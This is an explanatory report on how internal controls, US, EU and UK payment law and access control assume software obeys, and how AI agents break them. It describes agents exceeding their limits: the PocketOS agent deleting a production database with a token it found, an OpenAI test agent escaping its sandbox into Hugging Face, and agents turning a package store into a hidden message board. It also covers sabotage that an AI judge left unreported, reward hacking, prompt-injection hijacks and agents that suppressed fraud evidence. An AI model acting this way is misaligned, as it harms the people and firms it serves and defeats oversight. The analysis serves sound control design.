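# Institutions that assume their software follows instructions, and what breaks when it does not

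## How safeguards divide the world into people and tools

Organisations protect money, records and decisions with controls, which are rules, checks or technical barriers that prevent or detect error and misconduct. Examples include a spending limit, a locked cabinet and a requirement that two people sign a cheque. Most controls exist because a person with access might steal, lie or stop paying attention. But organisations treat software as equipment, like the cabinet. It may break and should be tested, but they don't write rules to guard against its motives.

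AI agents do not fit well as either people or tools. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with little or no human approval of each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. Sometimes an agent deviates, meaning that it does something the people it works for neither instructed nor would have allowed. Safeguards for tools contain little that would catch this, and safeguards for people depend on fears and habits that an agent may lack.

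### One invoice and five controls

Suppose a builder sends a company a $48,000 invoice for roof repairs. A clerk enters it in the accounts system, a manager approves it, and the bank sends the money. Such a payment usually has five controls: a permission, a second approver, a log, a signature and a penalty. US federal agencies take the logic of these controls from *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which officials call the Green Book. It is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, and the current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026.

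A clerk logs in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is acting. The credential lets the clerk enter invoices but not release payments. GAO allows only "persons acting within the scope of their authority" to authorise and execute transactions, and tells managers to update access rights when employees change jobs or leave. This works when identities last. A clerk keeps the same name and login for years, so an administrator who reviews the access list now and then will mostly keep up with it, but an agent may exist for only minutes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that designers built identity and access systems for humans with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes giving every running copy of an agent its own persistent identifier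 and a registered purpose, because a valid key shows very little about who or what is using it.

Segregation of duties is auditors' term for splitting a sensitive task so that no one party can both start and approve it. For example, a clerk enters an invoice and a manager approves it. GAO concedes that the split cannot rule out fraud, because two employees may collude. It still helps, because a dishonest clerk has to find a colleague who will join in, and asking is risky.

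People do refuse instructions to cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants to carry out other people's instructions. The participants followed only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat outright, even though refusing cost them money.

The value of a second approver is much less clear when that approver is also an agent. *AI Security Priorities* rates this arrangement as weaker than two separate humans. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. These were staged case studies, so they don't show how often this would happen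 in real offices, but they do show that a check can fail without the two agents conspiring.

A manager who approves invoices can read those that one clerk enters in a day, but an agent can produce far more. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people who must approve actions they did not start will tire and begin to approve them without checking.

The accounts system writes an audit trail, a record of who did what and when, which lets investigators reconstruct actions later. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, says that users are also less likely to get round security policy if they know that the system records what they do. If an agent replaces the clerk, investigators can still reconstruct its actions from an accurate record, but the record deters only someone who minds being found out. The safeguard also depends on users working at a human pace. NIST thought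 that reading the trail by hand in real time was "almost never feasible" on large systems with many users, so somebody usually reads it afterwards, and a human clerk can do only a limited amount of damage before then.

The company may also want the site supervisor to sign an attestation that the builder finished the roof. An attestation is a person's signed statement that something is true, or that they have checked it, with penalties if the statement is false. The accounts department relies on this statement instead of inspecting the roof itself, because the supervisor could lose their job or be prosecuted for a false signature. An agent has no job to lose, and it can produce the same statement with a name beneath it without checking the roof.

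All of this depends on the penalty. GAO treats a higher chance of detection and prosecution as a deterrent in its own right, and its fraud risk factors describe a person who has an incentive or is under pressure, sees an opportunity, and can rationalise taking it. DeBardeleben stresses that fear of consequences works before the act, while the clerk is still deciding. After an agent misbehaves, engineers can retrain the model, take away its tools or shut it down. Each of these may prevent a repeat, but the agent did not weigh any of them as a threat when it acted. Researchers dispute how far organisations can extend controls made for people to agents. Reid and colleagues expect permissions, split duties and audit trails to carry over, but they agree that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent.

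### What the rules presume of software

The presumptions about software are simpler. It has no aims, it repeats itself, and it acts only at someone's command.

This is a fair description of most software in an accounts department. A program that compares the builder's invoice with the purchase order doesn't get bored or take bribes. If it catches a mismatch in testing, it will catch the same mismatch next month. GAO generally considers automated controls more reliable than manual ones because they are "less susceptible to human error". The Green Book lists artificial intelligence among the means of automated attack, and it asks managers to weigh the risks that AI software poses to the accuracy of information. Neither passage covers an AI system that holds a credential and releases payments.

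The same presumption shapes what investigators look for. NIST explains that an audit trail can often separate operator errors, where the system may have done exactly as instructed, from errors the system created, for example through badly tested code. But an agent could pay the wrong account because of a sentence in an email, even though the operator gave a sound instruction and the code ran as its engineers wrote it. An investigator with only those two categories will probably blame the operator or look for a bug.

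Contract law took a similar view of programs that make deals. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its drafters reasoned that an automated program is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously as well as automatically, and they left it to the courts to adjust the definition if that happened. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's purchasing agents can probably still bind their users to a deal, even with no human review. This result is sensible for a builder who wants to be paid. It decides who bears the loss, but leaves open whether the agent did what its user asked.

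Each of the three presumptions weakens with an agent. The word "aims" is awkward because it suggests an inner life, but Reid and colleagues use such words in a limited sense. They say an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. That sense is enough for designing controls. An ordinary program stops or crashes when a barrier blocks it, but an agent running in a loop observes the failure and may try another route.

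*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models in identical regulatory contexts, each with a legal rule embedded in the task. Compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Some models followed the rule however it was phrased, some only when it was phrased as a command, and some only when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Pressure from simulated employees could make a compliant agent break the rule or a non-compliant one follow it. A company that tests an agent with one wording therefore learns less than it would from testing an invoice-matching program. Yet Reid and colleagues point out that copies made from one specification share its flaws, so the same mistake can appear in all of them at once, which is unlikely among employees who think for themselves.

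It is harder to notice when the presumption about commands fails, because a person still gives the first instruction. The agent then chooses the steps that follow, some of which the person may have refused.

### Four ways the presumption fails

Software can depart from an institution's expectations in four ways, and the evidence for each is different. The builder's invoice provides an example of each.

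1. A fault: the code does something its owner did not intend. A bug in the accounts program pays the builder twice.
2. A hijack: the agent obeys someone else's text. Hidden words in the invoice file name a different bank account, and the agent sends the money there.
3. Overreach: the agent pursues its task by forbidden means. Told to clear the backlog by Friday, it finds the manager's saved login and approves the invoices itself.
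4. Delegated misconduct: a person has the agent cheat for them. The clerk tells the agent to write a delivery note for roof tiles that never arrived.

Institutions have decades of experience with software faults. That history is good evidence of how they trust tools, including how long officials go on believing a wrong balance and whom they blame for it. By itself it does not show how agents behave, because a bug does not look for a way round the control that stops it. Many bugs also produce the same error whenever the same conditions return, which is how engineers find them. Claims about hijack, overreach or delegated misconduct need evidence from tests of agents or from real incidents involving them.

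A hijack usually works through prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text placed in its material and follows it as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request and the contents of an invoice both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to keep them apart. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* cites AgentDojo, a test environment in which untrusted content read through an agent's tools hijacked realistic tasks. Phishing does something similar to human clerks, though a clerk who receives odd payment instructions may ring the builder to ask. The permission check does not help in either case, because the credential is genuine. The paper proposes putting the decisive checks outside the model. A payment system should refuse to proceed whenever it cannot verify the mandate or the approval, whatever the agent has concluded.

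Overreach involves no outside attacker. One form is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure in a way that defeats the task's purpose. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance or remove the diagnostic that shows the problem. The run would then finish, but the evidence that something was wrong with the physics would be gone.

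A much larger case came in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. An agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and, while looking for solutions to the benchmark, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, which no human had directed individually. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because on the available evidence the agent never abandoned its objective. OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploitation and had lowered its tendency to refuse, so the incident is a poor guide to how often an accounts agent would overreach. It is better evidence about the log, since investigators could reconstruct the intrusion in detail, but only after it had happened.

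In delegated misconduct, the agent may do exactly what its user says, but the user wants something the employer would not have allowed. Köbis and colleagues studied both the user and the agent. In one task, participants privately saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine, they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Only about 15% chose honesty.

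The other half concerns who carries out the instruction. When four language models from 2023 and 2024 were asked in writing to cheat outright, they complied with about 95% of requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in a tax-reporting task, far above the human rates. A general reminder about fairness reduced compliance, and an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's message, reduced it most. But someone has to write such a ban for each task, and a user who wants to cheat won't do it.

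Some newer models show the reluctance that makes a second approver worth having, and others show almost none. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) told agents to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect a company, and in most of the experiments the agent complied. GLM 4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, complied every time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro nine times in ten. Of OpenAI's models, o3 refused and GPT-5.2 always tried to warn other employees in the building. An accounts system that checks only the credential cannot distinguish models that refuse from models that comply.

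## Payments: when a transfer counts as authorised

When a bank receives a payment request, it has to decide whether its customer authorised the payment, mostly by checking credentials such as a card number, a password or a code sent to a phone. If a thief steals a consumer's card, US law makes the bank bear most of the loss. If the consumer lends the card to a friend who spends too much, the consumer usually has to pay.

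An AI agent that shops is much more like the friend. Suppose a traveller tells her agent to buy a flight for under $400, and it buys a non-refundable one for $1,900. The airline is real, the ticket is in her name and the card details are correct. Her chance of getting the money back depends on how the agent paid, because the US has separate rules for debit cards, credit cards and wires.

### Debit cards

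Regulation E, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. Actual authority means permission that the consumer really gave. The traveller gave permission to spend $400, so at first sight the $1,900 payment counts as unauthorised, at least if she doesn't take the flight.

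But under an exception quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E*, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies the exception even when that person, perhaps a relative or colleague, goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) presumes that sharing a login with an agent counts as giving access, though it finds no clear framework in Regulation E for the disputes that follow.

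On this reading, the traveller loses the whole $1,900. Telling the bank afterwards would protect her only against the agent's next purchase. An unauthorised payment would cost her at most $50 if she reported it within two days of discovering it, or at most $500 if she reported it later but within 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026).

She could still contest the payment. The same white paper notes that the bank has to prove authorisation, and it leaves open whether the exception applies to agents. The regulation also lists an "incorrect" transfer among the errors a bank must put right, but that seems unlikely to help with this flight, since the bank sent exactly the amount the airline requested. Law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes.

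The bank would have to decide fairly quickly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a typical deadline of ten business days for a preliminary finding and 45 days for a final one. The bank may have little to examine in that time. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

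### Credit cards

Regulation Z uses a broader idea of authority. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Implied authority covers steps a task normally requires, even if nobody mentioned them. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe. An airline that receives valid card details and the cardholder's name has some reason to think the agent may buy the ticket, whatever limit the cardholder set in private.

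State law decides whether such authority exists. In a federal appeals case that FindLaw reproduces, both sides agreed that the person who charged a company's American Express card had no actual or implied authority. The company's protection still depended on whether that person had apparent authority. The official comment on Regulation Z repeats the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, and again the cardholder is liable.

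The Consumer Bankers Association calls the standard's application to agents unclear "at best". Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's analysis, argues that the standard probably covers an agent that oversteps, and the comment's wording supports that reading. The traveller could owe $1,900 if the purchase counts as authorised and nothing if it doesn't. Liability for unauthorised use is capped at $50, and the cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders over the internet with only the card number.

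If she paid by credit card, she has another ground for disputing the charge. Goodwin explains that a cardholder may dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If she wins, the card issuer credits her account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss through a chargeback, which reverses the card payment. Her case would be weak if the airline delivered the ticket as described. But Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, says that issuers tend to side with the cardholder when nobody has a signed record of the instruction, so the airline could lose $1,900 even though it did nothing wrong. Suresh leads agentic commerce at Worldpay, a payment processor that has merchants as customers.

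### Wires

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wires and business payment orders. It is a model law that all fifty states have adopted in nearly identical form. Suppose the traveller's employer lets the agent book her flight and pay for it by wire.

The bank and the employer have usually agreed on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* makes a payment order that passes the procedure binding on the customer "whether or not authorized", provided the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank shows that it followed it in good faith. An agent that holds the employer's credentials passes the procedure normally, so the employer bears the $1,900.

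Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* contains a narrow exception that lets the customer recover by proving that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with payment duties or someone who had gained access through the customer's systems. This helps a company whose bank suffered a break-in, but is unlikely to help one that gave its agent the codes.

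The same law gives the employer better protection if it arranges this beforehand. The bank must also comply with any recorded instruction that restricts which payment orders it may accept. If the employer had told the bank in writing to refuse travel payments above $400 from this agent, and had given it reasonable time to act, the bank could not rely on the security procedure to justify paying $1,900.

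Few companies record their limits in a form that software agents can read during a transaction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a payment between two imagined agents, one acting for a bank and one for a corporate customer's treasury. The systems check credit limits and value thresholds. But the treasury agent's delegation and the bank agent's limits of authority are kept in documents and separate systems that neither agent can read while the payment is under way, so nothing checks the instruction against the delegation.

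### Is software a "person"?

All of these rules describe authority in terms of persons. Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation Z, reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines the term the same way. Article 4A defines the sender as the "person giving the instruction", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-103*.

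The traveller pays even if the exception for people who were lent a card cannot apply to a program, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the consumer. If the agent is a tool, the traveller made the payment herself, so it was not unauthorised. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, she gave that company access and the exception applies.

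Her best argument is probably that the company initiated the payment without authority, and that the CFPB's comment on relatives and colleagues should not extend to a commercial product. A consumer has much less basis for judging an agent than for judging whether her brother is careful with money. No regulator has settled the point. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

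The wording matters less for wires. Article 4A includes indirect causes, so an employee who set up the agent would probably count as having caused the order, even if the company argued that no "person" did.

Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled, and sees the real uncertainty in disputes between users and the companies that provide agents. This is persuasive when an agent oversteps after its user handed over credentials, but less so when an outsider hijacks the agent with text that steers it (prompt injection). The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody obtained the access device through fraud or robbery, but a prompt injection attacker doesn't need to obtain the device.

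The agent itself cannot compensate anybody. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law does not allow an agent to be legally responsible. The traveller could sue the provider for exceeding her instructions, and Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, from what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. But a lawsuit over $1,900 may cost more than it recovers. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, partly because providers' terms often require arbitration and rule out class actions. The PYMNTS panel heard a New York enforcement attorney argue that AI providers should bear these losses.

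### What fraud screening looks for

The bank has no reason to block the flight purchase. Suresh describes fifteen years of fraud screening that uses device data, typing speed and mouse movements to catch a human pretending to be someone else. The traveller is who she says she is, and a $1,900 airline ticket is an ordinary purchase. The bank never receives the chat containing the instruction to stay under $400.

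A later investigation can miss it too. The CFPB lists steps that a credit card issuer may take, such as comparing the purchase with the cardholder's past spending, checking the delivery address and comparing signatures. Only one listed step, asking the cardholder, concerns the card user's authority.

Screening can also wrongly block a payment. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes how this happens under 3-D Secure, the protocol that card issuers use to authenticate online shoppers. The issuer's server analyses up to 150 data elements to judge whether the cardholder is present. An agent connects from a data centre and produces no typing rhythm, so the server requests proof that a human is present, often a code sent by text message. The agent has no phone, so the payment times out. A $350 flight and a $1,900 flight would both fail this way, and both can go through once a card network gives the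 agent a recognised credential.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) is more optimistic about existing controls. It argues that chargebacks can undo purchases outside an agent's authority and that a credit limit stops an agent from buying what its user cannot afford. Credit limits do cap losses, but the bank sets them according to how much the traveller can repay, so a $10,000 limit would not block a $1,900 charge.

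### Europe and the UK

European law places more weight on authentication. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent proofs of identity, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* explains that liability for fraud depends partly on each payment provider's authentication and fraud controls. Suresh says these requirements, as written, can stop an agent's purchase from completing. Visa's answer is to use passkeys, which confirm identity on the user's own device. Visa says they link every payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. Passkeys are good evidence of who gave the instruction, but they are a reliable guide to the $400 limit only if the system recorded that limit correctly.

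The European Commission proposed rules specifically for buying agents on 11 November 2026. Under Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, as Chargeflow summarises it, consumers could have an agent ask before every contract, ask only in cases they define, or buy without asking within its mandate. The traveller could require confirmation for purchases above $400. The proposal is not law and does not cover contracts for financial services.

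In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented, and the payer can consent in advance. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, describes a hypothetical small business whose AI agent settles routine invoices below £1,000 and pays a fraudster because of hidden text in one of them. The owner consented to the agent settling invoices, but it is unclear whether that consent covers a payment made on a fraudster's instructions.

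The business might turn instead to the UK's scheme for reimbursing victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send money. Freshfields (2026) explains that the victim's bank must repay most claims, up to £85,000, and split the cost equally with the bank that received the money. But RUSI points out that the scheme's definition covers a fraudster who deceives a consumer and leaves open what happens when the fraudster deceives software. The traveller's flight would not qualify in any case, because no one defrauded her. Her claim would depend on what she had consented to. The Treasury closed a consultation on consent and liability for agent payments on 6 October 2026 and had not published a response by mid-November.

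### Card network rules and signed mandates

The card networks have moved faster than legislators. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow describes the 24 October edition, which requires an agent provider to verify the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before storing a card credential. Instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may use only criteria the cardholder defined, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

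The same edition makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent provider does. Visa can disqualify a provider that breaks the rules, but it has added no dispute procedure for agent purchases. An agent that ignored the $400 limit would have broken Visa's rule about the cardholder's criteria, but the traveller would still have to use the ordinary dispute process.

Other companies have different arrangements. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, although the company runs Agent Pay, a programme for registered agents. According to Suresh, American Express promises to back card members' purchases through registered agents, which could leave the traveller better off than with Visa. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, and for now its users approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. If the traveller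 reads the screen, she will see $1,900 before she pays. Chargeflow reports that OpenAI also plans pre-approved purchases, which would remove that chance to see the amount first.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to preserve the user's instruction. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* describes AP2's two signed records, called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user told the agent to do, including details such as a price limit, a preferred merchant and whether the purchase must be refundable. A cart mandate records the specific purchase. Either the user approves the cart, or the agent completes the purchase within the limits the user set earlier.

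A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single character of the document changes. A valid signature on the intent mandate therefore proves that somebody with the traveller's key signed those exact words. If they set a $400 limit and the cart costs $1,900, a payment system can detect the conflict and refuse the payment. It could also refuse the non-refundable ticket if she had asked for a refundable one. This improves on a bank that sees only the card, because the check happens outside the AI model and before any money moves.

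A signature cannot prove that the user read the mandate or that it says what she meant. If the agent left out the price when it turned her spoken request into a mandate, her signature would still be valid and would count as evidence against her. The signature also cannot show why the agent chose one flight over another. Goodwin gives the example of a ticket that satisfies every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

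Some other protocols protect the payment more than the choice of what to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol includes a signature that identifies an approved agent and another that covers the payment credentials. Stripe and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses a payment token that works only for one merchant and one cart total. The token prevents a dishonest shop from charging more than that total, but if the agent has put a $1,900 flight in the cart, the token will be for $1,900.

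All this assumes that the agent pays by card. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. These payments settle at once, and nobody has a right to reverse them through a chargeback. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents told to save money may choose such payment methods because they are cheaper. The traveller might not learn which protections she had lost until something went wrong.

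### How well agents choose

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers tested agents' choices in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home repair firms. The customers' agents searched, exchanged messages, compared offers and paid. Because the researchers invented the customers' needs and the businesses' prices, they could work out how good each purchase was.

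The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to consider, but did worse when they had to find the businesses themselves. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A company could exploit this by answering quickly, without cheating.

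The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the buyers, with methods that ranged from fake credentials to prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses under prompt injection. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's agents would be manipulated in the same ways. They do show that an agent can choose badly or be manipulated while staying within a spending mandate. A customer who signs for a meal under $30 has authorised a $25 meal whether the agent picked the first restaurant to reply or was hijacked by the restaurant it paid.

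### Knight Capital and limits set in advance

Limits on an agent are of little use if they depend on a person noticing a problem in time. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an ordinary software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described what happened in an October 2013 order. No AI agent was involved, so the case is relevant only to speed and supervision.

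Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders arrived with that setting, Power Peg started and did not stop, because an earlier change had disconnected the counter it used to detect when an order was complete.

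In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Another tool displayed the firm's growing positions, but it relied on someone watching the screen. When engineers responded, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the fault worse.

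Knight's controls fell short of the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to automatically reject orders before they reach the market if they exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must keep direct control of these checks and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight checked some orders individually, but it had not linked the account where the unwanted shares accumulated to a firm-wide limit that could stop further orders. It paid a $12 million penalty.

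The market access rule applies regardless of why an order is wrong. The same approach would work for the traveller if her bank or card network enforced a $400 limit on the credential it gave the agent. The limit would block the $1,900 purchase whether the agent had misread her request or obeyed hidden text on a website, but it would not block a $390 ticket with an impossible connection.

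## Access control: permissions that presume the holder's purpose

A card network can block a $1,900 payment because the request includes the amount. Much of an agent's work inside a company, such as opening files, changing settings and deleting records, involves no amount. The company limits this work through access control, the rules for who may do what on its computers.

Access control has four parts: an identity, a credential, permissions and a log. The identity is the name of an account, such as a payroll officer's or a backup program's. The permissions list the operations the account may perform and on which data. When a request arrives, the system checks the credential, looks for the operation among the account's permissions, allows or refuses it, and records the result in the log. Some systems also check the time of day or the user's location.

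None of these steps concerns the reason for the request. A payroll officer with access to salary records can open them to correct a mistake or to find out what a neighbour earns. To prevent the second use, the employer relies on the officer's sense of what the job is for, and on the chance that someone will read the log and ask about it.

### Spare permissions

Ordinary programs have no understanding of their purpose, but this has rarely mattered. Suppose a company runs a program that emails a sales report every night, and an engineer gives it an account that can delete the sales database as well as read it. This violates the principle of least privilege, which says that an account should have only the permissions its work requires. But the program contains no instruction to delete anything, so the extra permission will matter only if the code has a serious bug or someone steals the credential.

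Suppose an AI agent takes over the report. One night the report fails because the disk is full. The agent could finish it by deleting old tables to free up space, and its account has permission to do so. If it does, the log will show a valid account performing an allowed operation, exactly as it would if an engineer had ordered the deletion.

An engineer could read the old program's code to predict what it would do with its account. Nobody writes an agent's steps in advance, so a cautious engineer has to consider everything the agent can reach. This may be more than its own account allows, because people often leave passwords and keys in files, and an agent can use any it can read.

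Companies have deliberately given agents more access because it makes them more useful. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), a year earlier the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine there, and its developers get more done. The company says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, but the damage a failure could do grows as agents become more capable.

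### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), a coding agent deleted its production database, the live database its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It took nine seconds to delete the database and all the backups attached to the same storage volume, using a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post headed *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

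The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers can make mistakes without affecting customers. Its task did not involve the live database. According to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup’s Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), published by a security vendor, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and looked for a fix without being asked. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a key that one program uses to send commands to another. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for any operation, including deletion. The agent used it and encountered no safeguards.

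Hackread calls this credential a root token, meaning one with unlimited authority. Calling it "a token for managing domains" can also be accurate, because that phrase describes what its creator wanted it for. Access control enforces only the token's permissions. The token was genuine and its permissions included deletion, so the request passed every check. The staging environment offered no protection either, because the token worked on the live system.

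Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the agent ignored a safeguard forbidding destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. The safeguard was evidently an instruction to the model and not a technical barrier, since the deletion went through. Railway's systems could have held the request until a person confirmed it, but they carried it out immediately.

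PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, and its customers temporarily lost access to their records and bookings. Crane said three months of reservations were gone, though Mallett reports that the company recovered its data two days later.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it had been trying to fix the mismatch. This reply, which the post calls a confession, is fairly weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what produced the original request. The stronger evidence of overreach is that the agent had a task in staging but deleted a database in production.

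Crane is also an interested party. In his post he blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", but PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. His complaint about the design still holds, whoever was most at fault, because one request with one credential was enough to destroy both the data and the backups.

### A shared credential at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Much of the report covers the intrusion, but it also describes how staff responded to a series of warnings, several of which came before the break-in.

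Agents in OpenAI's research environment needed software packages, and the company wanted them to fetch these from an internal store instead of the open internet. By design, many research workloads used the same credential for the store. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note there, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They did not have to exploit any vulnerability, because the credential already allowed this. OpenAI had issued the credential for fetching software, but the store could not distinguish packages from messages.

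Sharing a credential also makes logs less useful. If forty workloads use the same one, a log entry shows that one of them made a request, but not which. OpenAI does not say that this slowed its investigators. They traced suspicious activity to the right evaluation, so they must have had other evidence, but separate credentials would probably have let them identify the responsible run immediately. The company's report lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the risks that its controls should have addressed.

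### The alert of 27 June

The table shows what OpenAI noticed and what it did, according to its report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and let the run continue |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
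| 7 July | No new alert | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the store | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Files that the agents had stored outside the company contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |
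| 21 July | No new alert | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The first alert in the table came two weeks before the break-in, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came about a week after it. Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

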